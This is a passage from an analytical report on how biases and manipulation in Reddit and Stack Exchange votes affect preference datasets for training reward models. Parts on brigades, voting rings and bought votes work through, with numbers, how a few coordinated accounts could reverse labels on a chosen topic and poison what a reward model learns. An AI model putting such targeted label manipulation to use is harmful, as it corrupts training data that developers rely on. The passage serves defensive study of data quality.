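CVA adjusts for what readers can see before they read an answer, and assumes that nothing else affects both the answer's standing on the page and how people vote on it. In practice, Liu and colleagues adjust only for length, which they call a limitation. They suggest adding features such as images, code and the author's reputation.

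Reputation is a known gap in CVA's corrections, since Dev and colleagues measured an effect of gold badges. CVA would count some of this effect as quality, so an answer by a well-known author would keep part of its unearned advantage.

Quality is harder to deal with because it attracts both early and later votes. Dev and colleagues tried to solve this problem by using the timing of answers. CVA gives each answer its own quality value, which helps, but the penalty pulls these values towards zero. The herding and position terms can then include some of the effect of quality, and the method would correct too much.

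The method also assumes that everyone who chooses an answer reads it and votes, but real readers often do neither. If 1,000 people read one answer and 30 read another, and each gets 20 upvotes and no downvotes, the second pleased a far larger share of its readers. CVA cannot detect this difference because the archive doesn't record people who read an answer without voting. CVA corrects for how position changes the balance between upvotes and downvotes, but the main effect of a high position is that more people see the answer. Lee and colleagues found that upvotes dominate in every community they studied, so the balance alone is often a poor guide to which of two answers is better.

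### Tests on Stack Exchange

Liu and colleagues began with simulated votes on answers whose true quality they had set themselves. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 if two rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, two rankings put a share (1 + τ)/2 of pairs in the same order, so τ is easy to convert into the accuracy of preference labels.

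In the simulation based on the Politics site, τ was 0.38 for raw scores, 0.483 for the Chinese Voting Process and 0.488 for CVA, so adding position barely improved on the earlier model. Labels from raw scores would be right for about 69% of pairs, and labels from either model for about 74%. The simulated voters followed CVA's own equation, so conditions were close to ideal, yet about a quarter of either model's labels would still be wrong.

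No one knows the true quality of real answers, so Liu and colleagues used two substitutes, the tone of the comments under each answer and a helpfulness rating from GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. They tested the 120 largest communities, using a sample of questions from 17 very large ones.

One measure was the squared distance between an answer's place in the corrected ranking and its place in a ranking based on comments or GPT-4o's ratings. CVA had a smaller total distance than both raw scores and the Chinese Voting Process in 94 of the 120 communities when judged by comments, and in 93 when judged by GPT-4o. On rank correlation, it beat both in 89 and 90 communities, respectively. These counts don't show how large the improvements were. Judged by GPT-4o's ratings, CVA failed to improve on the rank correlation of raw scores in 23 communities.

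The table gives the rank correlations with GPT-4o's ratings in six communities.

| Community | Raw scores | Chinese Voting Process | CVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Ask Ubuntu | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| React questions on Stack Overflow | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| MathOverflow | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Philosophy | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Code Golf Meta | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

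On Politics, the correction raises the share of pairs that agree with GPT-4o from about 54% to 63%, so more than a third of the labels would still disagree. On Philosophy, the gain is about one percentage point. On Code Golf Meta, where users discuss how to run a site for programming puzzles, raw scores did best. They also did best there when judged by comments, with a correlation of 0.17 against 0.11, although Liu and colleagues write that CVA came first in all eight communities they present in detail.

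Some of the variation may reflect real differences between communities. According to the fitted values, voters on mathematical sites tend to follow the majority but are less influenced by position, while position strongly influences voters on Ask Ubuntu. Both effects are weak on the sites where users discuss a community's own policies, so votes there need less correction. A correction fitted to one community may therefore be wrong for another.

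#### How good the substitutes are

Votes may agree poorly with GPT-4o because the votes are bad or because GPT-4o is a poor judge of what experts on a site find helpful. Liu and colleagues justify using GPT-4o partly by GPT-4's strong results on a set of factual questions, which are weak support for trusting GPT-4o's ratings of MathOverflow answers or political arguments.

The two substitutes are also less independent than they appear. GPT-4o rated the tone of the comments and the helpfulness of the answer in response to a single prompt, which included an instruction to consider the comments when judging the answer. Some of the agreement between the two sets of results therefore comes from the prompt. Liu and colleagues argue that comments are less biased than votes because they take more effort to write. But commenters also see an answer's position and score, so a popular answer may attract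 friendlier comments for the same reasons it attracts upvotes.

The baseline may also look worse than it should. Liu and colleagues removed later votes on accepted answers before fitting their model. If they calculated the raw scores from the same reduced data, accepted answers would rank lower than they do on the site, which would account for some of CVA's advantage.

The minimum number of answers also limits the results. The Politics data contained 1,161 questions and the MathOverflow data only 998. Position bias is strongest on pages with many answers, so a correction can help most there. The results provide little evidence about questions with two or three answers, which can also supply preference pairs.

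### Training on corrected votes

No published study appears to have trained a reward model on votes corrected with CVA or the Chinese Voting Process. Better labels would probably help, but how much is hard to predict. It depends mostly on whether the answers that gain votes from position and herding share a style the model could learn.

The closest experiment, in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), used simulated annotators with cognitive biases rather than forum votes. It trained a reward model based on Mistral 7B on their choices, keeping the labels but giving each pair less weight the more biased the preferred answer looked. A developer could likewise give less weight to a pair of comments when the winner was posted much earlier or spent most of its time at the top of the page. This would be less drastic than SHP's rule, which discards every pair in which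 the earlier comment won.

To test CVA directly, researchers could train two reward models on the same Stack Exchange pages, one with labels from raw scores and the other with labels from corrected votes. People who had never seen the votes would then compare answers, and the better model would be the one that predicted their choices more often.

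## Heavy voters, accidental votes and reflexive downvoters

Corrections for position and herding treat every vote as an opinion of the answer, but some voters hit the arrow by accident, never read the text or downvote almost everything. A small minority of users cast most of the votes, so one person's habits can affect thousands of scores.

### Who votes

Reddit users can choose to make their votes public. *Cura* (He, Gordon and colleagues, 2023) used these public votes to build a system that predicts which posts chosen members of a community would upvote. The sample contains 1,966,122 votes on 518,798 posts from 18 subreddits on subjects such as politics, science, gender and jokes. Upvotes make up 74% of the sample, and the most active 10% of users cast 86% of the votes.

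The average user in that top tenth therefore cast about 55 times as many votes as the average user in the rest. Heavy voters get only one vote per post, like everyone else, but they vote on so many pages that a dataset reflects fewer people's tastes than its number of voters suggests. A common measure of this concentration is the effective number of voters, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each voter's share of the votes. For 100 users with this split, it is at most about 13. If the heavy voters share a mistaken preference, collecting more pages will repeat the mistake instead of averaging it out.

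An opt-in sample can show that voting is very uneven among people who publish their votes, but not how uneven it is across all of Reddit. The setting for publishing votes appears on the old version of the profile page, so long-standing users may be more likely to find it. Reflexive downvoters may prefer to keep their votes private, in which case the true share of downvotes is above 26%. People who read without voting don't appear in the sample. The sample also covers votes on posts, while preference pairs consist of comments.

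Concentrated voting distorts scores only if heavy voters' tastes differ from other people's. Individual tastes do vary. He and colleagues found that a post's score predicted their selected users' votes 65.9% of the time, while a model that also considered the voter and the post's content reached 82%. When they curated r/teenagers using the predicted votes of members active in r/Feminism and then those of members active in r/MensRights, the two groups favoured noticeably different posts. Neither result shows whether heavy voters judge answers better or worse than everyone else.

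On Stack Exchange, the reputation rules further limit who can vote. According to Stack Overflow, 175,000 users cast 870,000 votes in April 2023, while another 72,000 tried to vote 166,000 times and could not. That is about one failed attempt for every five successful votes. Newcomers now have "free votes", so recent scores may reflect the opinions of less experienced users than older scores do.

Even fewer people cast the first votes, which have the most influence on later ones. In *GuessTheKarma*, Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues (2018) surveyed players of the image-comparison game described earlier, most of whom probably came from Reddit. About 63% said they voted on Reddit posts, but only 13% said they voted in r/new, the feed where posts first appear. Comments have no such feed, so the first votes on them come from people who reach the thread early.

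### Voting without reading

For *Consumers and Curators* (Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger, 2017), 309 Reddit users installed a browser extension that logged their clicks, page loads and votes on the site for a year. They voted on 41,540 posts, 73% of them without first opening the linked content or the comments. Many of these votes must have been based on the headline.

Among participants who voted, 31% looked at the content or comments before fewer than a fifth of their votes on posts, while 17% did so before at least four-fifths. The researchers found no correlation between how much people voted and how often they voted without looking, though they had expected frequent voters to be more careless. Even if a dataset builder could identify the heaviest voters, removing them would therefore not remove the votes cast without looking.

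The participants were volunteers who knew the extension was recording them, and the extension worked only on Reddit's website in Firefox and Chrome. Some may have read an article elsewhere before voting on the link. More importantly, a post in a Reddit feed often shows little more than a headline, whereas a comment appears on the page in full. A person who votes on an answer has usually had the full text on screen, so the 73% figure should not be applied to preference pairs. The participants cast about 4.6 times as many votes on comments as on posts, but one can't tell from a log of clicks whether they read a comment to the end. There appears to be no comparable measurement for forum answers.

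If people do vote after reading a few lines, their votes could harm a reward model more than random noise would. Such votes would favour confident openings and tidy formatting, which the model can learn to reward, and would be unaffected by a mistake in the fourth paragraph.

The layout of a page may make this more likely. A user replying to Stack Overflow's announcement of new voting buttons pointed out that the arrows are at the top of an answer and have often scrolled out of sight by the time a reader finishes. Those readers have to scroll back up to vote, unlike people who stop early. If this changes who votes, long answers get a larger share of their votes from people who only skimmed them. This is one user's plausible explanation, and nobody has measured the effect.

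### Accidental votes

Accidental votes are either stray or reversed. A stray vote is one the user never meant to cast, as when a thumb touches an arrow while scrolling, and it puts the score off by 1. If the user meant to vote in the other direction, the vote is reversed and the score is off by 2.

The table shows what a single accident does to a pair when it counts against the answer that should have been ahead.

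| Intended margin | After a stray downvote | After an upvote cast as a downvote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | tie | label reversed, margin 1 |
| 2 | margin 1 | tie |
| 3 | margin 2 | margin 1 |

If two answers have the same score, the pair drops out of the dataset. A single stray vote can create a label by breaking a tie, though it can't reverse one. If two answers should both have a score of 3, a stray upvote on either makes it the preferred answer by 4 to 3.

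The same margin is less reliable when more people vote. Suppose 1% of people who mean to upvote press the down arrow by mistake, and nobody means to downvote. Two Reddit comments that should have scores of 3 and 2 have three votes between them, apart from the automatic upvotes, and the label is reversed about 2% of the time. If the scores should be 101 and 100, there are 199 such votes, and the label is reversed about 35% of the time.

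Other sources of error make narrow margins even less reliable. In *GuessTheKarma*, Glenski and colleagues left out pairs of low-scoring images because beta testers found them unfair. They described a score of 5 against 4 as "essentially a toss up", though this was their judgement rather than a result of the experiment. According to *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Reddit's administrators have vouched for the accuracy of the site's rankings since July 2014, but not for that of the displayed scores. A displayed difference of one or two points may therefore not exist in the underlying votes.

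#### How often accidents happen

No forum appears to have published a rate of accidental votes. The closest figure comes from Stack Overflow. After users complained that they were voting by mistake when they tried to click a post's score, the site checked how often people undid their votes. In April 2023, 8% of voters undid at least one vote. They did so on roughly 26,000 posts, a number equal to about 3% of all votes cast that month.

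This 3% isn't an error rate for training labels, because it includes votes that people undid after changing their minds and leaves out slips that voters didn't notice. The unnoticed slips are the ones that affect a dataset, since an undone vote no longer counts toward the score. Voters have five minutes to correct a mistake, after which the site locks the vote unless someone edits the post.

Accidental votes may often go unnoticed on phones. One user replying to the announcement reported voting by mistake on a phone a few times a day. Another said the new buttons made votes almost impossible to see on some sites in the phone's dark theme, so accidental votes would go unnoticed. These are anecdotes from people who disliked the design, but they describe the errors that undo data misses.

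Stack Overflow had tested the new buttons and found that they increased voting by 28%. It presented this as a success, while critics suggested that people were trying out an unfamiliar button or voting without reading properly. The total number of votes can't show who was right. The extra votes would improve training data only if they were about as well considered as the existing ones.

Accidental votes on Stack Exchange are probably upvotes more often than downvotes, because the traditional rules let some users upvote but not downvote. More users scroll past the answers near the top of the page, so those answers would gain more accidental votes, which would add slightly to position bias. The size of this effect is unknown.

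Software can also produce accidental votes. Stack Exchange discovered that when two voting requests arrived at almost the same time, its system could record two votes by the same user on one post. The fault had existed since the site's first day and had produced about 13,000 duplicate votes on Stack Overflow and 3,000 on Mathematics, nearly all of them apparently accidental. Stack Exchange deleted the duplicates and set up a daily clean-up for new ones.

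These duplicates are too few to matter much on Stack Overflow, where the total from all those years equals about 1.5% of the votes cast in April 2023 alone. Smaller sites may have had a higher rate. Biblical Hermeneutics, a site about interpreting biblical texts, had about 950 duplicates. A copy of the data made before the clean-up would still contain the duplicates.

### Reflexive downvoters

A reflexive downvoter presses the intended arrow, so neither undo data nor a search for duplicates would reveal the problem. If this person downvotes both answers in a pair, the margin and the label stay the same, but the score ratio changes. For example, scores of 5 and 3 become 4 and 2, which raises the ratio from 1.67 to 2.0.

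This matters because some developers train only on pairs with a high ratio, and Stanford gives a ratio of 2 as an example of a stronger signal. The pair in this example now passes a filter of "2 or more", although the downvoter expressed no preference between the answers. For scores a and b, with a > b > 1, one downvote on each raises the ratio by

(a − b) / (b(b − 1)).

A reflexive downvoter who lowers both scores in a pair by one point raises their ratio by 0.33 if the scores were 5 and 3, but by only 0.02 if they were 50 and 30. A single reflexive downvoter therefore has little effect on high-scoring pairs. Raising the ratio to 2 takes four such downvoters when the scores are 20 and 12, and twenty when they are 100 and 60.

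Low-scoring pairs may instead drop out of the dataset. When a reflexive downvoter turns scores of 3 and 2 into 2 and 1, the second answer falls below SHP's minimum of 2. Someone who upvotes everything lowers the ratio between scores, turning 4 and 2 into 5 and 3, so the pair fails the ratio filter. Upvotes outnumbered downvotes by almost three to one in the *Cura* sample, so reflexive upvoters may well be more common than reflexive downvoters.

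Reflexive downvoters who read only the top of the page vote mainly on the leading answer, which narrows its margin over the other answer in a pair. On Stack Exchange, one downvote can also create a training pair where none existed. Under the formula that Askell and colleagues used, two answers without votes have the same value and can't form a pair. A single downvote gives one of them a value of −1, and the other becomes the preferred answer. If the downvote comes early, later voters may see the lower score and downvote the answer too.

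#### Is habitual downvoting common?

There appear to be no published figures on what share of an individual user's votes are downvotes on Reddit or Stack Exchange. An overall share of 26% could mean that everyone downvotes about a quarter of the time, or that a tenth of the votes come from people who always downvote and the rest from people who downvote 18% of the time. The *Cura* data links votes to usernames, so researchers could use it to find out which is closer to the truth, at least for people who publish their votes.

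A person can cast a high share of downvotes without voting by reflex. *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (2014) found that people who received 75% upvotes gave upvotes only 67% of the time, so it can be normal for a well-liked user to downvote a third of what they vote on. It also found that people downvoted others more in the week after receiving a negative evaluation than in the week before, so some downvotes that look like a fixed habit may be a temporary reaction to bad feedback. In both cases the vote reflects the voter's mood or standards as well as the answer.

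Other downvotes express a real opinion, but not about quality. *Negative Ties Highlight Hidden Extremes in Social Media Polarization* (2025) examined 3.1 million votes that 8,604 people cast on comments on Menéame, a Spanish social news site. The site's guidelines reserve negative votes for spam and content that breaks the rules, but people use them mainly to show disapproval. These voters respond to what a comment says, unlike reflexive downvoters. Their votes could harm a reward model more than downvotes on everything, which teach it nothing about the text.

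According to Stack Overflow's *What is reputation?*, downvoting an answer on Stack Exchange takes 1 reputation point from the voter and 2 from the answer's author. An upvote on one of the voter's own answers earns 10 points, so a single popular answer can offset many downvotes. The voter usually gets the point back if the site deletes the downvoted answer, and there is no penalty for downvoting a question. The penalty therefore falls mostly on people who downvote answers good enough to avoid deletion, though it is too small to stop an established user.

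The effect of the rules on the number of downvotes is uncertain. A user in the discussion of the new buttons wrote that more than 90% of registered users' votes on Stack Overflow were positive, compared with about 60% of the anonymous feedback from other visitors. Rules that suppress downvotes would produce such a gap, but the two groups differ in other ways, and many registered users could upvote but not downvote.

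*Should Arqade opt in to the 1 reputation voting experiment?* describes a plan to let every registered user on Arqade, Stack Exchange's video game site, upvote and downvote, and to remove the reputation penalty for downvoting answers. Comparing individual users' votes before and after the change would provide better evidence of how much the penalty restrains habitual downvoters, but no such results appear to be public.

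#### What a downvote is worth

The Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* publicly shows who rated each comment beneath its articles and whether the rating was positive or negative, so anyone can see how individual users vote. *Unpacking polarization* (2023) used ratings from 2014 to 2021 to map which users agreed with or opposed one another. Negative ratings were less common than positive ones and could carry a stronger signal, so the study gave them slightly more weight when two users had little history with each other.

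Treating a downvote as evidence of a bad answer is reasonable for most voters, but not for a reflexive downvoter. Suppose one person downvotes 40% of bad answers and 5% of good ones, which makes them eight times as likely to downvote a bad answer as a good one. Suppose a reflexive downvoter downvotes 95% of bad answers and 90% of good ones, so their downvotes are almost no evidence of quality. Their rare upvotes are more useful, because they upvote 10% of good answers and only 5% of bad ones.

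He and colleagues weighted votes to account for this. When they trained their model, a vote counted for less the more votes the same user had cast in that direction, and downvotes counted 1.5 times as much as upvotes. For a user with 990 downvotes and 10 upvotes, each upvote therefore counted 66 times as much as each downvote, before a further adjustment for how other people had voted on the post. The weights also kept the most active users from dominating the training. The researchers used the weights to predict individual votes and did not test them on a reward model.

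Developers who use Reddit's or Stack Exchange's public scores can't apply such weights, because the scores don't identify the voters. A downvote subtracts one point whether the voter found a serious error or downvotes out of habit.

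## Brigades, voting rings, bought votes and bots

Organised manipulators choose a specific answer and arrange votes for or against it, unlike reflexive downvoters, who downvote whatever answer they come across. Manipulators differ from one another in who controls the accounts and in what they want.

| Kind of manipulation | Who controls the accounts | Usual aim |
|---|---|---|
| Brigade | Many real users, each with their own account, often from another community | To bury a view or punish a person |
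| Voting ring | A group of friends, or one person with several accounts | To earn reputation for its members |
| Bought votes | A seller acting for a paying customer | To draw attention to a product, story or cause |
| Voting bots | Software, on behalf of whoever runs it | Any of these, with less labour |

The categories overlap, since a vote seller may fill an order with bots, and one person may control every account in a voting ring. Bots can also write answers, which is a separate problem because the votes on those answers may be honest.

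### Why the choice of target matters

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs of answers, and the better answer in each pair leads by 10 points. If each leading answer gets one careless downvote, all 1,000 labels stay correct. An attacker who puts 11 downvotes on each of 90 leading answers reverses 90 labels with 990 votes, slightly fewer than the careless voters cast. If the attacker also upvotes the weaker answer, each account shifts the margin by two points, so six accounts are enough to reverse each pair.

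Ninety wrong labels in 1,000 is an error rate of 9%, which would do little harm if the errors were random. But an attacker's targets usually have something in common, such as a product they mention. If 100 of the pairs concern that product and include all 90 targets, then 90% of the labels about it are wrong. On that product, the reward model learns the opposite of what honest voters preferred. Adding pairs on other subjects lowers the overall error rate but doesn't correct this.

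Attackers need even fewer votes if they act early, because later voters tend to follow a planted vote and the vote changes where the answer appears. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, one random downvote made a new comment 46.6% less likely to reach a score of 2,000, although the uneven groups make the figure uncertain. A brigade often arrives late, after someone has noticed a thread and linked to it, so it needs many votes. Members of a ring know when a friend is about to post, so they can vote early and may need only a handful of votes.

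### Brigades

Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues (2018), in *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web*, searched 40 months of Reddit data for attacks by one community on another. (This Kumar is not the first author of *ComPO*.) They began with 137,113 posts that linked to a post in a different subreddit. For each one, they counted the comments that members of the linking subreddit made on the linked thread in the 12 hours before and the 12 hours after the link appeared. They compared these counts with those for a similar thread that nobody had linked to.

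Comments by these members rose by a factor of 1.6 on average on the comparison threads and by a factor of 8.8 on the linked threads. Kumar and colleagues counted a link as a mobilisation if comments rose by a factor of more than 1.6, which gave 22,075 cases. A classifier labelled the linking post hostile in 1,809 of them. In one, a user of r/conspiracy linked to a thread in r/Documentaries and called the people there brainwashed. Several members followed the link and posted angry comments.

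The study's count works out to about 45 hostile mobilisations a month across all of Reddit. This figure is rough because the classifier was right only 80% of the time, and the figure leaves out brigades that organised elsewhere or voted without commenting. The study counted comments, so it does not show how many votes the attackers cast.

Less than 1% of the communities that posted links started 74% of the conflicts. They tended to target communities with similar subjects and opposing views, such as r/mensrights and r/againstmensrights. A dataset's exposure to these attacks therefore depends heavily on which subreddits it includes. SHP, whose largest source is r/askengineers, is probably less exposed than ComPRed, which takes more than half of its training pairs from subreddits on gender and sexuality.

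In the month after the attack, the attackers commented more often in the target community than before, while the members who had responded to them commented less. If the same is true of voting, a brigade can change who judges later answers, and removing the attacked thread from a dataset would not undo that.

#### What a brigade does to a pair

Suppose a question in an anti-gun subreddit has two answers. The first supports gun control and has a score of 14. The second, which a visitor posted later, opposes it and has a score of 3. Twelve members of a pro-gun subreddit follow a link, downvote the first answer and upvote the second. The scores become 2 and 15, which reverses the preference label.

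SHP's minimum score of 2 doesn't remove this pair. A thirteenth attacker would lower the first answer's score to 1, which would remove the pair, so the minimum can filter out a larger attack but miss a smaller one.

SHP's timestamp rule doesn't help either. Attackers who comment usually do so after the people they are attacking. The rule keeps a pair if the brigade pushes an attacker's comment ahead of an earlier answer, but discards it if the earlier answer keeps its lead. The labels that remain from an attacked thread may therefore favour the attackers even when most of their attempts failed. No one appears to have published a search of SHP for brigaded threads, so how often this happens is unknown.

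#### Inferring conflict from downvotes

Datta and Adar (2018), in *Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit*, used scores instead of links. They took Reddit's 743 million public comments from 2016 and looked at users who had written more than 100. If a user had written more than ten comments in a subreddit and most of them had more upvotes than downvotes, they called that subreddit the user's "social home". If most had more downvotes, it was an "anti-social home". When many users had a social home in one subreddit and an anti-social home in another, Datta and Adar recorded a conflict between the two.

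Only 23,409 authors, about 2% of the prolific ones, had both kinds of home. Of these, 82% had just one anti-social home, so most got on well elsewhere and clashed with a single community. Conflicts between subreddits were often mutual.

This method detects conflict between communities, but it cannot identify a brigade. It assumes that a subreddit's downvotes reflect the views of its own members. Outsiders who came only to vote would leave no comments for the method to trace. If they downvoted regular members often enough, the method would label the subreddit an anti-social home for its own members.

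Nor can the method separate visitors whose comments are abusive from visitors whose opinions are merely unpopular, since both get low scores.

#### Users' accounts

Several people whom Magu and colleagues interviewed about gun policy described brigades. One supporter of gun control stayed out of some subreddits because of "an online army just downvoting your posts". Another interviewee's post received mass downvotes even though the subreddit largely shared its view. According to Magu and colleagues, Reddit collapses a comment once its score falls to −5, so readers who might disagree with the downvotes are less likely to see it.

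In the second case, the participant said that a moderator had blamed bots and complained that the problem had lasted about a year. Magu and colleagues treat it as an example of brigading. The people involved could see only that the score had dropped, which could have been caused by a brigade, bots or many members disliking the post. Interviews like these show that users believe brigading is common and that this belief affects where they post, but they can't measure how many of the votes came from brigades.

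### Voting rings on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow users have a reason to cheat for reputation, because it brings privileges on the site and may impress employers. In *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow*, Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues (2021) studied how users cheat by reading the sites where members discuss how the network is run. A search for "voting ring" returned 8,551 posts. They read a random sample of 1,697 and found 74 that described some form of cheating.

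They sorted the cheating into six types. Voting rings came up most often, which they take as a sign that rings are the most common type. But the search phrase was bound to find more rings than any other type, so the ranking is weak evidence of how common each type is on the site.

Some rings work on a single page, where one member asks a question, others answer it, and they all upvote one another. In one post, a user complained that students from a single university had created dozens of accounts, asked poor questions and answered them with mostly plagiarised text. Other users upvote a friend's posts across many pages. This probably does more damage to preference data, because a ring's own page may have no outside answer to pair with, while a friend's answer on an ordinary page is compared with answers that received honest votes.

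A ring can also control the accepted mark when one of its members asks the question. Under the formula that Askell and colleagues used at Anthropic, an accepted answer with three upvotes from the ring scores 3. A better answer that isn't accepted needs at least 11 upvotes to score higher. If it has 5 to 10, the two answers tie and can't form a pair. WorldPM's formula is less vulnerable because it counts acceptance as only one extra upvote.

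Two of the other types also affect answer scores. In revenge voting, someone downvotes several posts by a person who has annoyed them. In badge hunting, a group tries to earn a member the badge for an answer that scores at least 20 on a badly rated question. Such an answer would pass most filters that remove narrow margins.

#### Finding rings without seeing votes

Stack Overflow's public data does not show who cast a vote, so Mazloomzadeh and colleagues looked for suspicious patterns in the posts. They built a network of 21,072 users, each of whom had exchanged answers with at least one other user. They used a standard algorithm to divide the network into clusters, then flagged isolated clusters whose members answered one another unusually quickly, accepted all of one another's answers, or posted very similar text. A second method flagged individual users whose reputation rose much more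 sharply from one quarter to the next than that of other active users.

They then checked the flagged users' public reputation histories and found that Stack Overflow had taken points away from about 60–80% of them. The methods therefore agree fairly well with the site's own detection. Nobody knows whether the remaining 20–40% were cheats the site had missed or innocent users, such as two colleagues who help each other promptly and could look much like a ring.

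In some clusters, Stack Overflow had penalised only one or two members, and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suspect the rest escaped notice. They warn that researchers who use Stack Overflow data may be including low-quality or incorrect posts from such users. A developer could exclude the flagged clusters from a preference dataset, but this would also remove some honest answers.

### Bought votes

Reddit votes are cheap to buy. In 2016, two journalists got a pair of invented stories onto Reddit's front page for less than $200, according to SiliconANGLE's *Move over, Facebook* (2016). The Next Web (2017) describes a publicity campaign that spent $255 on Reddit upvotes, and its article became the most popular one on r/politics. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) found a seller advertising upvotes at $0.02 each, though an advertised price doesn't show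 that the seller delivers the votes or that Reddit doesn't remove them.

Each label from the *Skywork-Reward-V2* annotators cost an estimated 10 to 70 cents, enough to buy 5 to 35 fake upvotes at 2 cents each. On a page where the leading answer has a score of 4, five upvotes for another answer are enough to change the label.

There is little research on how bought votes affect scores. Carman, Koerber and colleagues (2018) studied this in political and non-political threads in *Manipulating Visibility of Political and Apolitical Threads on Reddit via Score Boosting*. Most published prices come from journalists or from people who were promoting something. Successful campaigns make better stories than failed ones, so their accounts probably exaggerate how well bought votes work.

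The security firm Thinkst tested fake accounts on a larger scale. According to Vice's *Researchers Apologize for Gaming Reddit with Fake Accounts*, its researchers easily pushed posts to the top of r/netsec, a security subreddit that then had about 130,000 subscribers. They had less success on r/worldnews, which had more than 6 million, but could still reduce a post's score from 70 to 30. Moderators of r/netsec identified only 20 of the 50 fake accounts.

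The difference between the two subreddits matters for training data. Honest votes outnumber fake ones on a busy page, which gives it some protection, but most answers in a preference dataset come from quieter pages. But few people have a reason to pay for votes on an answer about sourdough, and the incentive is strongest where someone asks what to buy. Novaknown argues that this incentive has grown because chatbots now repeat Reddit recommendations, so a planted review can reach people who never visit the site.

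Fake accounts often attract no votes. DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* examined 944 accounts that Reddit had linked to a Russian influence campaign, and more than two-thirds had no karma, Reddit's running total of the votes a user's posts have received. Accounts like these contribute few preferred answers to a dataset, although they may have voted on other people's answers.

### Detecting coordinated votes

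Only a forum's owner can see which account cast each vote. Reddit publishes only a net score, and Stack Exchange leaves voters' names out of its public data. This secrecy makes revenge voting much harder, because users can't see who downvoted them, but it also prevents a dataset builder from checking whether the same 20 accounts decided hundreds of labels. Some Reddit users choose to publish their votes, but that doesn't solve the problem, because people who manipulate votes have good reason to keep theirs private.

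#### Vote fuzzing

Score fuzzing hides from manipulators whether their votes count. If the site showed exact counts, the operator of a detected bot could cast one vote, see that it had not counted, and switch to a new account.

Reddit has changed what it fuzzes. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* reports an experiment from 2013 and 2014, when Reddit altered a post's separate totals of upvotes and downvotes but guaranteed that the difference between them was correct. A post with 60 upvotes and 20 downvotes might have shown 75 and 35, leaving the score at 40. When Reddit removed the separate totals in July 2014, it also stopped guaranteeing the exact score, so fuzzing may now affect training pairs whose scores are close.

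The same experiment suggests that Reddit relied at the time on detecting votes that favoured particular targets. The researchers' programs cast more than 120,000 votes over five months, and regular checks found no sign that Reddit had blocked them. The researchers were confident that every vote had counted because the programs, unlike most vote spam, had not favoured any subreddit, author or type of content. Such detection would miss random votes, but random votes also do the least harm to a reward model.

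#### Clues available to outsiders

Outsiders cannot see who cast each vote, so they have to rely on indirect evidence. During a dispute over Bitcoin's design, a Reddit moderator called BashCo recorded how quickly comments gained or lost points. Bitcoin Magazine reports that several outspoken supporters of one proposal received upvotes almost instantly, while dozens of its opponents received rapid downvotes. BashCo argued that the pattern would have been more mixed without a political motive. Nobody could tell from the data who was responsible, and the people who received the upvotes may not have known about them.

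Text and account histories are weaker evidence. In *Cross-Subreddit Behavior as Open-Source Indicators of Coordinated Influence*, Pilaud and McCulloh (2025) looked for suspicious behaviour among 63 people active in both r/Sino, which supports the Chinese government, and r/China, which is often critical of it. They classed 42 of the 63 as unusually negative on at least some topics. Because this warning sign applies to two-thirds of the group, it can't pick out the few who may be coordinating, and they had no confirmed cases to test it against.

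Users' suspicions may also be wrong. BuzzFeed News' *Reddit Has Become A Battleground Of Alleged Chinese Trolls* describes complaints about r/geopolitics and a Canadian subreddit. Reddit said an initial check of both found no sign of coordinated activity.

#### Looking for voters who move together

A researcher with full voting records could search for accounts that vote alike too often. Jahn, Rendsvig and Stærk-Østergaard (2023) developed a method for this in *Detecting Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior in Likes on Social Media*. They had first bought 100 Twitter likes for $3.85, which lifted a test message to the top of the main feed for Danish politics, where it stayed for several hours.

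The Condorcet jury theorem holds that a large group can reach the right answer by majority vote if each member votes independently and is right more often than not. Suppose 101 readers each choose between two answers, and each has a 60% chance of choosing the better one. The majority is right about 98% of the time. Adding 20 accounts that vote at random lowers this only to 97%, but adding 20 that all vote for the worse answer lowers it to about 51%.

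The method is meant to find the 20 accounts and remove their votes. It arranges the votes in a table, with a row for each user and a column for each post, and reduces the table to the few patterns that explain most of the differences between users. It then groups users who follow the same patterns. A further calculation uses information about the posts' quality to select which groups to treat as inauthentic. The remaining users form a "jury", and only their votes count.

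Jahn and colleagues tested two versions on simulated voters so they would know which accounts were cheating. Both versions made the majority's verdict much more accurate. The version that allowed more flexible group shapes caught more of the coordinated accounts.

The simulation is easier than a real forum because its honest users vote independently and only on quality. On Reddit, people who share a political opinion or a sense of humour often vote alike without coordinating. A method that treats similar voting as a sign of cheating could remove the honest members of a close-knit community and keep a careful manipulator whose accounts don't always vote together. Jahn and colleagues also point out that neither Reddit nor the other large platforms release enough data for researchers to test the method on real votes.

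### What the platforms remove

Both forums prohibit vote manipulation. Reddit told Vice that it has dedicated teams and technology to detect manipulation. On Stack Exchange, repeatedly voting for or against the same person counts as serial voting, and the site reverses such votes when it finds them. It also cancels votes when it deletes an account that took part in a ring. In one case that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues quote, a moderator deleted a ring member's account, and Stack Exchange staff manually cancelled the votes of friends who had made more useful contributions.

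In June 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, wrote that the site revokes nearly 2 million inauthentic votes a day, according to PPC Land. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* gives the same figure and adds that Reddit now uses language models to look for suspicious behaviour from the moment someone creates an account. In April 2026, Reddit said it was removing 100,000 automated accounts a day.

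Reddit had about 121 million daily users early in the year, so two million revoked votes a day is roughly one for every 60 users. Without the total number of votes, we can't tell what share were fake. The figure also counts only the votes that Reddit caught, so a higher one next year could mean more manipulation or better detection.

The figure may not cover votes on comments, either. Social Media Today describes the 2 million as votes on posts. If that is accurate, the figure is weak evidence about preference labels, which come from votes on comments.

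Stack Overflow did not share information about reputation fraud, so Mazloomzadeh and colleagues turned to users' discussions.

#### What remains after a vote is revoked

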